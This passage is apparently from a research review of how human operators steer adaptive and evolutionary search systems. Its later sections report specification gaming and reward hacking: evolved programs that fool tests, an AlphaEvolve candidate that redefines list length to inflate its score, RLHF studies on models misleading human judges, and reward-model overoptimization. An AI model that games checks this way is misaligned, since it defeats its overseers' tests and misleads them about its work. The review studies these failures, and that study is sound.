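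Four studies in the survey started new searches from good solutions to earlier problems, a technique called seeding, to reach a suitable configuration faster. This should help when the problem has changed only slightly. For example, if the operator introduces a cost limit of $38, A becomes unacceptable, but B and its neighbors are still good starting points.

Seeding can mislead the search when the old population is too uniform. If 90 of 100 candidates are near-copies of B, all using the same power-hungry type of server, the search may spend many generations making small savings on that server before it tries another type. Mixing a few old solutions with random ones would reduce this risk. The system should also re-evaluate the old solutions, since their scores may reflect last week's traffic.

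Human operators add a further delay. If an operator spends five minutes choosing between A and B, a planner like FEMOSAA would have run at least twice in the meantime, so the choice is based on past conditions. Cleland-Huang, Agrawal and colleagues (2022), in *Extending MAPE-K to support Human-Machine Teaming*, note that a static view of a system can become outdated within seconds or even milliseconds. They recommend live displays and a history that shows the operator why the system made earlier decisions.

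The operator and the planner can also work against each other. An operator might add a server by hand, and the planner might remove it two minutes later to save money. Cleland-Huang and colleagues call this a tug-of-war and give the crashes of Lion Air Flight 610 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 as the most serious examples. In both, an automatic system acting on a wrong reading kept pushing the plane's nose down while the pilots struggled to raise it. For the web service, the planner could treat the operator's change as a constraint for a set period.

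### Adapting within a design and evolving beyond it

Moving a weight or a reference point changes the trade-off among goals the system already handles. Adding a goal may require something the system was never built to do. Weyns and Andersson (2023), in *From Self-Adaptation to Self-Evolution Leveraging the Operational Design Domain*, distinguish the two cases using a concept from self-driving cars, the operational design domain. This is the set of conditions for which engineers built a system, including its requirements, constraints and operating environment. A system adapts when it switches between configurations inside this domain, and evolves when the domain itself changes.

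Their example is a network of battery-powered sensors with three radio power settings. The batteries last five to eight years at low power, three to five at medium, and one to three at maximum. Low power is enough to deliver 5 packets of data per second when there is little interference. When demand rises to 20 packets per second, medium and maximum power would both work, and the system switches to medium to save the batteries. If interference gets worse, it switches to maximum. These changes are adaptation, but the network can't deliver more than 30 packets per second at any setting, so an operator who wants 40 needs new equipment or software, such as a module that can switch between two radio frequencies.

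New goals count as evolution because requirements are part of the definition and because, in practice, the system may have no sensor for the new quantity, no model to predict it and no setting that affects it. The boundary depends partly on how the engineers wrote the original requirements. If they had built the web service with energy use as an optional objective, switched off at first, the operator could turn it on without leaving the domain.

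Weyns and Andersson propose a system that could carry out much of this evolution automatically. People could use a dashboard to add goals and constraints, comment on anomalies and advise on changes to the architecture. For a new goal, they would also specify an "evolution target," the new range of performance and conditions to cover. The system would then search a catalog of software components, test new designs in isolation, and install one that met the target. Weyns and Andersson describe the proposal as partly speculative. The system would depend heavily on people specifying the right target. If the target covered delay, cost and energy but not failed requests, configuration E could pass every test despite its error pages.

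### When to ask a person

According to *Guidelines for Artifacts to Support Industry-Relevant Research on Self-Adaptation* (2022), people in industry want operators to supervise self-adaptive systems without taking part in every adaptation, so that the operators don't become a bottleneck. The system then needs a way to decide when an operator's help justifies the delay.

Cámara, Moreno and Garlan (2015), in *Reasoning about Human Participation in Self-Adaptive Systems*, modeled this decision for software that collects sensor data from renewable energy plants. When new sensors join the network, the system needs another processing node. It can add one automatically, which raises capacity by 80 requests per second, or prompt an operator to do it. The operator can also redistribute the existing sensors, which raises the gain to 150. The system allows 50 seconds for the operator's attempt, compared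 with 10 for the automatic method, and falls back on the automatic method if the operator fails.

The system can ask only an operator who is on site and not busy. The chance of success is

*p* = *q* × (10 − *s*)/10,

where *s* is the operator's stress from 0 to 10 and *q* depends on training, from 0 to 1. Above 0.8, *q* is 1. From 0.4 to 0.8, it equals the training level, and below 0.4 it is only a third of that level. An operator with training of 0.9 and stress of 2 succeeds 80 percent of the time, while one with training of 0.6 and stress of 5 succeeds 30 percent of the time.

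Cámara and colleagues calculated the total benefit of each method for a grid of training and stress levels, weighting performance at 0.8 and cost at 0.2.

| Method | Average benefit |
|---|---|
| Always automatic | 112.75 |
| Always ask the operator first | 114.66 |
| Choose the better method for each operator | 118.17 |

Asking the operator was better in 45 percent of the combinations, but never when training was below 0.4. The paper reports that choosing case by case improved on the automatic method by 7.94 percent, but that figure is based on the average gap between the better and worse method in each case. By the averages in the table, choosing case by case was 4.8 percent better than always using the automatic method and 3.1 percent better than always asking.

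These results depend on assumptions about people that the researchers did not measure. The cutoff at 0.4 largely follows from the formula, where *q* falls abruptly from 0.4 to about 0.13. The averages treat every combination of stress and training as equally common, and the model assumes that the automatic method never fails. The operator in the model only carries out a task, so the model can't show when to ask someone whether the goal is right. Cámara and colleagues planned experiments with people to check their results.

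Cámara, Garlan and colleagues argue in *Evaluating Trade-offs of Human Involvement in Self-adaptive Systems* (2016) that the degree of human involvement should itself adapt to circumstances. Li, Cámara and colleagues used similar models in *Reasoning about When to Provide Explanation for Human-involved Self-Adaptive Systems* (2020) to decide when to give the operator an explanation. In the teaming approach of Cleland-Huang and colleagues, the monitor step also tracks the operator's workload and response times. The system can change the type and frequency of its alerts if responses slow down, and request help when its confidence is low.

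### How well researchers have tested these systems

The 2020 survey lists five "disappointments" with the field. In 76 of 97 cases, researchers gave no theoretical reason why their search algorithm suited the problem. Only 7 of the 43 studies that used weighted sums explained that choice. Most studies did very little to adapt the algorithm to what engineers know about the system, although dependency rules like FEMOSAA's can improve the results. The survey cites FEMOSAA as a good example, and two of the survey's authors also worked on it.

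The other two criticisms concern testing. Fifty-nine percent of the studies tested only one system, and simulators were more common than real systems. Many studies also chose questionable measures of success. In the survey's example, an engineer who needs full reliability would prefer a design from the second of two sets, but all nine of the common quality measures it tried ranked the first set higher.

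The survey also identifies human-centered search as a neglected opportunity and raises the question of how to keep unreliable human input from misleading the search. There is little direct evidence on this. FEMOSAA ran without an operator, Cámara and colleagues used a mathematical model of one, and Cleland-Huang and colleagues illustrated their framework with examples from a drone system. None of the three studies measured whether real operators improve an evolutionary planner's choices.

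*Generative AI for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2025), a review of how language models could help such systems, divides research on human involvement by purpose: learning users' preferences, making the system understandable, and collaborating with it. People actively correct the system's errors only in the last of these. *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (2025) describes a method that learns a model of the person's behavior and uses it to compute a strategy for the automation. The strategy is guaranteed to meet its goals only if the person behaves as the model predicts. In the case study, the model assumes a fixed delay of 50 milliseconds for each mental step, so it would not cover an operator who stops to reconsider the goal.

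## How searches exploit a wrongly stated goal

An operator reconsidering a goal needs some idea of how it might be wrong. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 first-hand accounts of unexpected results from researchers who run evolutionary searches. Some results were legitimate and better than anyone had expected. In the five cases below, the search met the written goal but not the intended one.

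| Cause | Written goal | Intended goal | What evolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing constraint | Best optical performance within a formal specification | A lens system that someone could build | A system with one lens more than 20 meters thick |
| Simulator fault | Low simulated stress on a landing aircraft, its pilot and the braking cable | A fast, smooth stop | Enormous braking forces that the simulator recorded as zero |
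| Faulty test | Output numbers in the right order | A program that sorts lists | A program that always returned an empty list |
| Faulty test | No mutant that copies itself faster than its parent in a separate test | Constant copying speed | Programs that stopped copying when they received the test's inputs |
| Trivial measure | Greatest height of a simulated creature's center of gravity | High jumps | Tall towers that never moved |

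The lens system obeyed every rule in the specification and performed twice as well as two families of designs that an earlier study had identified as probably optimal. Nobody had set a limit on thickness, presumably because no human designer would have come near it. Lehman and colleagues note that fitness functions often leave out what experts take for granted. An expert could have rejected this design at a glance, but nothing in its score indicated a problem.

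Robert Feldt was evolving software to control the brakes that stop a plane on an aircraft carrier. The simulator could not store very large numbers, so an extreme force sometimes rolled over to zero, and zero force meant zero stress. The goal was reasonable, and rewriting it would not have fixed this measurement error. Feldt became suspicious when nearly perfect scores appeared almost immediately, because he had expected the search to take many generations.

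The sorting program came from GenProg, an evolutionary system that repairs faulty software and scores each candidate by the number of tests it passes. The test checked only whether the output was in order, so the program passed by returning an empty list. A test that also compared the contents of the output with the input would have rejected it. In another GenProg experiment, the evaluator compared each candidate's output with target files. One candidate deleted the files, and the evaluator then gave perfect scores to that candidate and all the others.

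Correcting a goal can expose another loophole. When Peter Krcah tried to evolve jumping creatures, some runs produced the motionless towers in the table. Krcah then scored each creature by the height reached by the body part that started closest to the ground. Some scores rose nearly tenfold, but a look at the creatures showed that they still weren't jumping. They had a heavy "head" on a long, thin pole and fell over headfirst, swinging the foot of the pole high into the air.

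Charles Ofria wanted to hold copying speed constant in a population of self-copying programs so he could study something else. He tested every mutant separately and removed any that copied itself faster than its parent. Speeds stayed level at first and then began to rise, because programs had evolved that stopped copying when they received the test's fixed inputs. Ofria switched to the same random inputs that programs received outside the test. Programs then evolved that only sometimes did the tasks that sped up copying, so one that did such a task half the time had a 50 percent chance of passing. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying speed in the main environment and removing any program that outpaced its ancestors there.

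When an operator adds a check to a search, selection favors designs that pass that check. If the operator of the web service discards configurations that fail a five-minute reliability test, selection favors configurations that are reliable for five minutes, even if they fail later.

Researchers caught these problems because a score was too good, was reached too early or changed when it should have stayed constant, or because someone looked at the candidates. Lehman and colleagues advise inspecting simulated solutions regularly and searching for loopholes as an adversary would. Their collection can't show how often gaming goes unnoticed, since people could report only the cases they had noticed. The organizers also chose the accounts as a "greatest hits" from 90 submissions.

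### Why an incomplete goal can become harmful

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, asked when leaving something out of a goal is bound to cause harm, however carefully the rest is written.

In their model, a person values *L* attributes of the world, and the person's utility *U* rises with each of them. The attributes share limited resources, so a state *s* is possible only if *C*(*s*) ≤ 0, where *C* also rises with every attribute. Once the resources are used up, raising one attribute means lowering another. Each attribute also has a lowest possible value. The person gives an agent a proxy objective that covers only some of the attributes, and the agent keeps raising the proxy's value until it can go no higher.

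If this process settles, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value, because otherwise the agent could lower it and use the freed resources to raise the proxy further. This isn't always bad, since the gains might be worth more than the losses.

The main theorem describes when the outcome must be bad. Choose any level of utility *u*, however low. The person will end up at or below *u* if an omitted attribute can fall far enough, whichever attributes the proxy covers and whatever algorithm the agent uses. This holds exactly when the set

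{ *s* : *C*(*s*) ≤ 0 and *U*(*s*) ≥ *u* }

is compact for every *u*. Loosely, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than *u*. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that diminishing returns can produce this situation, because each further gain in a favored attribute is worth less for the resources it uses.

Suppose the web service has two attributes, speed *x* and reliability *y*, measured in points. They compete for the same servers, so *x* + *y* can't exceed 4. The operator wants as few complaints as possible. Each point of speed halves the complaints about slowness, and each point of reliability halves the complaints about failures:

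complaints per day = 16/2*ˣ* + 16/2*ʸ*.

The service starts with no points for speed and 4 for reliability, and the operator tells the search only to increase speed.

| Speed | Reliability | Complaints about slowness | Complaints about failures | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 16 | 1 | 17 |
| 1 | 3 | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 16 | 17 |
| 6 | −2 | 0.25 | 64 | 64.25 |
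| 8 | −4 | 0.06 | 256 | 256.06 |

For the first two points, the incomplete goal works well and complaints fall by more than half. Total complaints then rise, even though the search is still following the stated goal and complaints about slowness are still falling. The final total depends on how low reliability can go. The operator ends up back at 17 complaints if reliability can't go below zero, but with 256 if it can fall to −4.

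Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a content recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Whichever two attributes they put in the proxy, total utility rose at first and eventually fell below its starting level.

The theorem describes optimization that continues without limit, so a search with a small computing budget may stop while the incomplete goal is still helping. The NeurIPS (2020) meta-review of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* also records doubts about how well the results apply to real systems and how transparent the conditions are.

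More recent theory shows that a proxy can fail even when it leaves nothing out. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) considers a proxy that gives a small reward for a step toward the goal, as if that step were valuable in itself. Suppose an agent receives 1,000 for reaching the goal but then needs about 100 steps before it can try again, an average of about 10 per step. If the proxy also gives 50 for every step spent at an intermediate stage, the agent scores higher by staying there forever, even though 50 is only a twentieth of the final reward. An operator who rewards intermediate designs to get around a deceptive objective runs this risk if the score adds up rewards over time.

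### Whether an operator can correct the goal in time

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also studied a case where a person can replace the proxy or switch the agent off at regular intervals. Without further assumptions, the only safe choice is to switch the agent off immediately, because it might destroy a large amount of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy before the person can react.

They therefore assume that the agent is efficient, meaning that it lowers an omitted attribute only when this helps the proxy. The person must also choose the right attributes for the proxy, using a quantity called sensitivity:

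sensitivity of attribute *i* = (∂*U*/∂*sᵢ*) / (∂*C*/∂*sᵢ*).

An attribute's sensitivity is the utility gained from a small increase in it, divided by the resources the increase uses. If the proxy contains the most sensitive attributes and values them as the person does, any small step that improves the proxy also improves true utility. The person has to update the proxy before the agent moves outside the region where this holds. If the updates are frequent enough and the agent is slow enough, utility keeps improving until the most sensitive omitted attribute is as sensitive as one in the proxy.

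In the example, an attribute's sensitivity is about 0.69 times the number of complaints it causes. Speed's sensitivity starts at 11.1 and reliability's at 0.69, so speed is the right goal at first. When both attributes are at 2 points, their sensitivities are equal and the operator should stop.

How well this works depends on how often the operator checks. Suppose the search moves one point from reliability to speed every hour. An operator who checks hourly sees daily complaints fall from 17 to 10 to 8, and stops there. One who checks every three hours first sees the service at 3 points for speed and 1 for reliability, with 10 complaints a day. Failures cause most of them, so the operator tells the search to improve reliability instead. Three hours later the service is back where it started, with 17 complaints a day. If the operator continues like this, the total will alternate between 10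 and 17 from one check to the next. An operator who first checks after six hours will find 64 complaints a day.

Frequent checks don't help if the operator can't see the neglected attribute. In the model, the person sees the entire state of the world, including what the proxy leaves out. An operator whose dashboard shows only complaints about slowness would see the complaints fall from 16 to 8, 4, 2 and 1 and have no reason to intervene. Choosing the most sensitive attributes also requires the operator to know what matters most at each moment, but a goal is often incomplete because the operator has forgotten something.

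An ordinary evolutionary search doesn't meet the efficiency condition either. A mutation that makes the service less reliable but no faster leaves the score unchanged, so selection doesn't remove it. The search also doesn't have to move in small steps. A single mutation could produce configuration E, with its error pages, and the GenProg candidate that deleted the target files changed every score at once.

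But unlike the model's agent, which changes the real world as it goes, a search that runs in simulation harms nobody until someone puts a configuration into service. An operator who has ignored the search for hours can still inspect the final design properly and reject it. A planner like FEMOSAA, which puts a new configuration into service every two minutes, leaves much less time for inspection.

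Another remedy in the paper is to make the agent leave all omitted attributes unchanged. Any improvement in a suitable proxy is then a real improvement. But in the example, this restriction would prevent progress, because the servers are fully used and speed can't rise unless reliability falls. Combining the restriction with regular updates can lead to the best possible state, if the proxy covers both the most and the least sensitive attributes at each step. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that it is hard to protect a large and unknown set of attributes. They leave for future work cases where people are unsure of their preferences, people reason imperfectly, or groups disagree.

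### Feedback fooled by appearances

Instead of writing a goal, operators can ask people which results they prefer. The best-known studies of how this can fail come from reinforcement learning, in which an agent adjusts its behavior by trial and error to earn more reward. These studies are relevant to evolutionary search because some interactive systems also train a model to rate candidates in the user's place.

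Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which behavior was better. A neural network learned to predict the answers. It gave each clip a total reward *r*, and the predicted probability that a person would prefer clip A to clip B was

*P* = *e*^*r*(A) / (*e*^*r*(A) + *e*^*r*(B)).

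If A's reward is 1 higher than B's, for example, the network predicts that people will choose A 73 percent of the time. The agent then learned to maximize this predicted reward. People judged less than 1 percent of what it did. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour.

The timing of the feedback mattered. When Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the start of training, an agent playing the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless rallies. The network had learned only part of the goal from the early clips. Christiano and colleagues concluded that feedback has to continue while the agent learns, so that people can judge its new behavior too.

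Continued feedback doesn't help if the judges can't see what is wrong. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post about the same research, describes a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object. The agent instead learned to hold the hand between the camera and the object, so that it only looked like a grasp. The researchers solved this by adding thick white lines to help people judge depth.

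A later experiment seemed to show the same effect with language models. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), people had three to ten minutes to judge whether a model's answers were correct. After reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the models were no better at the tasks, but the rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1 percent on a question-answering task and by 18.3 percent on a programming task.

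These figures are now in doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report major bugs in the original code that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to game. When they corrected one of the experiments and ran it again, they found no support for the original claims. The training reward in the programming task came from running the two easiest tests for each problem, not from a model of human judgment, which makes the setup closer to GenProg's faulty tests than to the robot hand. Chandna and colleagues accept the general point that optimizing for human approval creates an incentive to mislead people.

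### Optimizing a learned judge too far

Even if people judge accurately, a model trained on their judgments will make mistakes, and a search can exploit those mistakes. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgments would have been expensive, so they used a large "gold" model in place of human judges and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller proxy models on up to 90,000 of its comparisons, optimized answers against each proxy, and scored the results with the gold model.

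One of their methods, best-of-*n*, resembles a single round of selection. A language model writes *n* answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. The other method was reinforcement learning. In both cases the true score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score continued to improve. For best-of-*n*, the true score followed

*R* = *d*(*α* − *βd*),

where *α* and *β* depend on the proxy and *d* measures how far selection has moved the answers from what the model would normally write. In technical terms, *d* is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for best-of-*n* equals log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. The true score peaks at *d* = *α*/2*β*. The table uses made-up values of *α* = 1 and *β* = 0.25.

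| Answers to choose from | *d* | True score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

With this proxy, choosing from 60,000 answers would give a worse result than choosing from 10. Gao and colleagues developed the formula using up to 1,000 answers, then tested its predictions with up to 60,000.

Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. Suppose longer answers are better in the training data, and the proxy learns to score them higher. Strong selection will then favor extremely long answers, for which more length is no longer better. The drift to large components in the software architecture search was similar, except that people had written those metrics by hand. Random error in the proxy can't explain the decline. If the proxy score were the true score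 plus independent noise of the same variance, an answer that scored 2 points above average would really be about 1 point above average. The operator would gain less than expected, but picking higher-scoring answers would still help.

Larger proxies and more comparisons reduced the problem, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies predicted preferences little better than chance. Adding a penalty for moving too far from the original model had much the same effect as stopping early. Gao and colleagues also calculated that if the operator retrains the proxy on fresh feedback *k* times at equal distances along the way, the true score after reinforcement learning should rise by *βd* log *k*, or 1.39*βd* for four rounds. This assumes that *α* and *β* stay the same from round to round.

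Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested repeated retraining. Over-optimization usually shrank over successive rounds as the proxy came closer to the true preferences. But with some ways of choosing each round's starting model, training often failed to recover from early over-optimization. Fresh feedback therefore may not be enough if the search continues from candidates that exploited the old proxy. After correcting a goal, an operator may need to restart from an earlier population.

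The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports similar declines when developers train a language model directly on preferences, without the separate proxy model that Gao and colleagues used.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how far a search can safely go with a given amount of feedback. They found that the achievable improvement grows roughly as

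√min(log *M*, *K*),

where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the KL divergence, or *d*² in the earlier notation. When *K* is small, further optimization helps. Once *K* passes roughly log *M*, the comparisons don't contain enough information to support more improvement, and the search risks exploiting the proxy's errors.

They tested the part of the rule that concerns *M* with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, much smaller proxies and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the square root of log *M* explained 99.2 percent of the variation in the best true score, compared with 57.1 percent for *M* itself. Log *M* without the square root did almost as well, at 99.0 percent, although the square root fit better for the larger proxies. Either way, returns diminish steeply. If improvement is exactly proportional to the square root of log *M*, going from 600 to 300,000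 comparisons increases it by only about 40 percent.

The rule allows more growth in the number of candidates an operator can choose from. For best-of-*n*, *K* is close to log *n* − 1, so *n* can grow roughly in proportion to *M*. With ten times as many comparisons, an operator could choose from about ten times as many answers.

The 400 judgments in a long interactive session are fewer than Aouad and colleagues used in their smallest test. Their figures don't transfer directly to a search over server configurations, because a simple model with a few adjustable weights would need less data than a neural network that scores text. They also assume in their theory that someone chooses the comparisons without knowing which answers are good. Interactive searches often base each question on earlier answers, which might make the same number of judgments more informative. Aouad and colleagues leave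 that possibility, and tests with real people, to future work.

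## Steering program evolution by rewriting the problem

In program evolution, a language model writes the variants, so the operator can steer the search in words. So far, operators have mostly done this between runs, by stopping a search, rewriting the problem and starting again.

### Deliberate edits

Google DeepMind's FunSearch (2023) and AlphaEvolve (2025) prompt a language model with some of the better programs found so far, and the model writes new versions. Because the model can infer what the code is for, it can replace a slow method with a faster one in a single step, a change that random edits to the text would almost never produce.

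Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, compare the two systems.

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| What evolves | One Python function of up to 10–20 lines | A whole file of up to hundreds of lines, in any language |
| Samples from the language model | Millions | Thousands |
| Time to test a candidate | At most 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, on many processors |
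| Scores | One | Several at once |
| Contents of the prompt | Earlier solutions | Earlier solutions, background and feedback |

The richer prompt is what gives the operator room to offer advice.

Georgiev and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. Most required finding an object that scores well on some measure, such as a graph or an arrangement of spheres. Georgiev and colleagues usually evolved programs that search for the object, rather than programs that write it down directly. In this "search mode", each program starts from the best object so far and has a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to find a better one. Its score is the score of the best object it finds. One slow call to the language model can therefore lead to millions of fast trials.

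Search mode, a human idea about how to state the problem, gave much better results than asking for the object directly. Problems that need a general rule were run in "generalizer mode" instead, in which a program has to work for many problem sizes and its score is averaged over them.

### The operator's three inputs

Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, list three things that an operator gives AlphaEvolve.

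| Input | What it does | Example for the web service |
|---|---|---|
| Problem statement | Goes into the language model's prompt | "Keep delay and cost low. Traffic comes in bursts." |
| Initial program | Serves as the first parent and is usually simple | A rule that adds a server when delay exceeds 200 ms |
| Evaluation function | Runs each candidate and returns its scores | Replay a day of traffic and return average delay and cost |

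The problem statement affects what the model tries, but selection uses only the scores. If the statement forbids failed requests but the evaluation function doesn't count them, a program like configuration E, which returns error pages, can still score highest.

The kissing number problem shows how much the form of the inputs matters. It asks how many spheres can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. An operator could simply ask for a new record, but an evaluation function that only accepts or rejects an arrangement gives the search nothing to climb. Georgiev and colleagues instead fixed the number of spheres, placed each one against the central sphere, and measured the total overlap:

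loss = Σ max(0, 2 − *dᵢⱼ*), over all pairs of spheres *i* and *j*,

where *dᵢⱼ* is the distance between two centers and each sphere has a radius of 1. An arrangement whose only overlapping pair is 1.9 apart has a loss of 0.1, and one whose only overlapping pair is 1.95 apart has a loss of 0.05. Both are invalid, but the search can tell that the second is closer. With this loss, AlphaEvolve raised the best known number in 11 dimensions from 592 to 593.

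### The interface study

Bäuerle and colleagues wanted to make this kind of rewriting easier. AlphaEvolve's first users inside Google DeepMind had to write scripts to set up a run and read text logs to follow it. Over nine months, the team designed a web interface with some of these users, including mathematicians and machine learning researchers. About 150 people inside the company were using it each month when the outside study began.

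In the study, 11 mathematicians from American and European universities had access for three months. Some programmed well and others rarely wrote code. Each had a 45-minute introduction, then worked on problems of their own choice in combinatorics, geometry and probability. They could ask the developers for help in a shared channel, and the researchers interviewed them after three or four weeks. The participants ran more than 2,300 experiments, about 200 each on average, and published several papers on what they found.

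To set up a run, the user describes the problem in a chat panel, and an assistant drafts the three inputs and code that draws each candidate. The developers put what they had learned about good setups into the assistant's instructions. For the kissing number problem, for example, the assistant would suggest a timed search rather than asking for the points directly. Participants didn't expect the first draft to be right. One spent little time on the description because it seemed easier to correct the assistant's guess.

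A full run can take days and thousands of calls to a language model, so the interface has a test stage that runs the setup in a sandbox and shows the resulting scores and pictures. A user who sees an obviously bad arrangement with a high score can fix the evaluation function before starting the full run. Participants relied heavily on this stage.

A critique agent, a language model with a list of loopholes the developers had already encountered, also reviews the setup at this point. Bäuerle and colleagues report that the agent was effective at catching common loopholes, but participants still ran into others during the search.

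Users follow a run on the dashboard, which shows how many programs the search has generated, executed and failed to execute, so they can see whether the run is still working. A chart tracks the best score, and bars below it show how often the search finds a new best program. Users can also read an automatic overview of the whole run, trace a program's ancestors in a tree, or sort the programs in a table. Selecting a program shows its picture, the object it built and a short automatic summary of its strategy.

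Participants usually judged a run by the shape of its score chart, the objects and the pictures rather than by its code, since a program could exceed 1,000 lines. These served much the same purpose as the robots' paths in the maze experiment. Most participants checked a new run several times on the first day and then once a day or less. Some kept a successful run going to see whether a simpler solution would appear.

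One participant in a study by Bäuerle and colleagues began work on a matrix problem with a series of short runs, each with a revised setup, and ended with runs lasting several days. Short runs reveal some loopholes that the test stage can't, because the search finds them only once it starts optimizing. They can't reveal every loophole, because a flawed score may guide the search well at first, as speed alone did for the web service.

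The interface handled repeated revision badly in some ways. Participants accumulated dozens of nearly identical experiments and had trouble telling them apart. One participant found that asking the assistant to change a single function sometimes destroyed the rest of the evaluation code. Such an edit could remove a check on gaming, and the user might not notice until the search had exploited its absence.

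### Partial credit

One conversation in the shared channel shows how an operator can repair a score. A participant wanted to slice every edge of a geometric figure with as few hyperplanes, or flat cuts, as possible. The search quickly found the easy answers and then got stuck. A member of the development team explained that the score was too sparse because it improved only when the search eliminated a whole cut and didn't measure progress toward eliminating one.

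The participant asked whether a design could get a score like 5.1, meaning that it used six cuts but was close to needing only five. They settled on giving credit for slicing most of the edges, with a high penalty for each one missed. One simple way to write such a score is

score = *h* + *λm*,

where *h* is the number of cuts, *m* is the number of missed edges, *λ* is the penalty, and lower is better. The table applies it to a figure with 192 edges, the number in a six-dimensional cube.

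| Design | *λ* = 0.01 | *λ* = 0.1 | *λ* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six cuts, no edges missed | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Five cuts, 3 edges missed | 5.03 | 5.3 | 11 |
| Five cuts, 20 edges missed | 5.2 | 7 | 45 |
| No cuts, all 192 edges missed | 1.92 | 19.2 | 384 |

With the lowest penalty, a design that does nothing ranks first. With the middle penalty, an incomplete design ranks above a complete one. The high penalty ranks complete designs first and still ranks nearly complete designs against each other, so the search can improve them.

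The participant also saw a possible flaw. In this kind of problem, a design that slices 99 percent of the edges may look nothing like one that slices them all. Partial credit would then lead the search into a dead end, as rewarding closeness to the exit did in the maze. Bäuerle and colleagues don't say whether the new score led to a better answer.

Georgiev and colleagues give some evidence that gradual scores help. In a problem about cylinders that all touch one another, a score based on the distances between cylinders worked better and faster than a count of the touching cylinders.

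### Gaming by programs that write code

Gaming was common in the interface study. In the most inventive case, a program created a new type of list and redefined what "length" meant for it. Suppose a program must return as many points as possible, and the evaluation function counts them by checking the list's length. The program could return ten points in a list that gives its length as 1,000. AlphaEvolve protects the evaluation function from editing, but the search changed the list that the function was measuring. An operator could prevent this by copying the points into an ordinary list before counting them.

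Random mutation would be very unlikely to produce this trick, but a language model can use the programming language well enough to write it in one edit. The same ability makes its variants useful and loopholes easier to find.

Participants discovered many of these problems when a run seemed to be going well. They then closed the loophole and started a revised experiment. One said it took a lot of effort to make the search look for what they actually wanted. The study doesn't report how many of the 2,300 experiments involved gaming, how many cases the critique agent prevented, or how long the others went unnoticed. Later work has measured automatic detection more carefully.

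The study has no comparison group that used AlphaEvolve without the interface on the same problems, so AlphaEvolve itself, or the mathematicians' skill, may have contributed more to the published papers than the interface did. Bäuerle and colleagues also built the tool they were evaluating, and their team helped participants with difficult setups, including the score for the hyperplanes. Participants had no strict limits on computing, which made it easier to try 200 experiments. Bäuerle and colleagues acknowledge that they have limited evidence of how effective individual features are.

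### Mathematical searches with and without advice

Georgiev and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve always did much better when an expert on the problem used it than when someone else did, and that insightful advice "almost always led to significantly better results." These are their impressions, not measurements from a planned experiment, though they also describe some runs with and without particular advice.

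| Problem | Without the advice | Advice | With the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nikodym sets (smaller is better) | *q*² − *O*(*q* log *q*) | A set of about *q*² − *q*^(3/2) points exists | *q*² − *q*^(3/2) + *O*(*q* log *q*) |
| Difference bases (lower is better) | No improvement on 2.6571 | Code for a known family of sets | 2.6390 |
| Kakeya needle problem, general rule | Worse than the best known rule at large sizes | Start from the best known rule | An extension of that rule to more sizes |
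| Hardy–Littlewood inequality, general rule (higher is better) | 1.5 | Hints from a published example | About 1.533 |

A Nikodym set is a set of points in a *q*-by-*q* grid such that every point of the grid has a line through it that lies inside the set, except perhaps for that point. The aim is to leave out as many points as possible. For *q* = 10,201, *q* log *q* is about 94,000 and *q*^(3/2) is about 1.03 million, so the second search left out roughly ten times as many points, ignoring constant factors. The advice told the model that a better answer existed but didn't include a method for finding it.

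For difference bases, the advice did include a method. A difference basis is a set of whole numbers whose differences include every number from 1 to *n*, and its score is the square of the set's size divided by *n*. The set {0, 1, 4, 6} produces every difference from 1 to 6 and scores 4²/6, or about 2.67. The previous record used 128 numbers to produce every difference from 1 to 6,166. AlphaEvolve couldn't beat it until the researchers supplied code for Singer difference sets, a known construction.

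These comparisons are informal because the researchers often added advice after a disappointing unaided run, and a second unaided run might also have done better by chance. Chance is a poor explanation for the Nikodym result, since the two answers grow at different rates as *q* increases, but it is harder to rule out for small numerical gains.

Advice wasn't always necessary. On the Kakeya needle problem, where the goal is to overlap thin triangles so they cover as little area as possible, search mode beat the best known construction for particular sizes within one or two hours without any hints. It needed help only to find a general rule.

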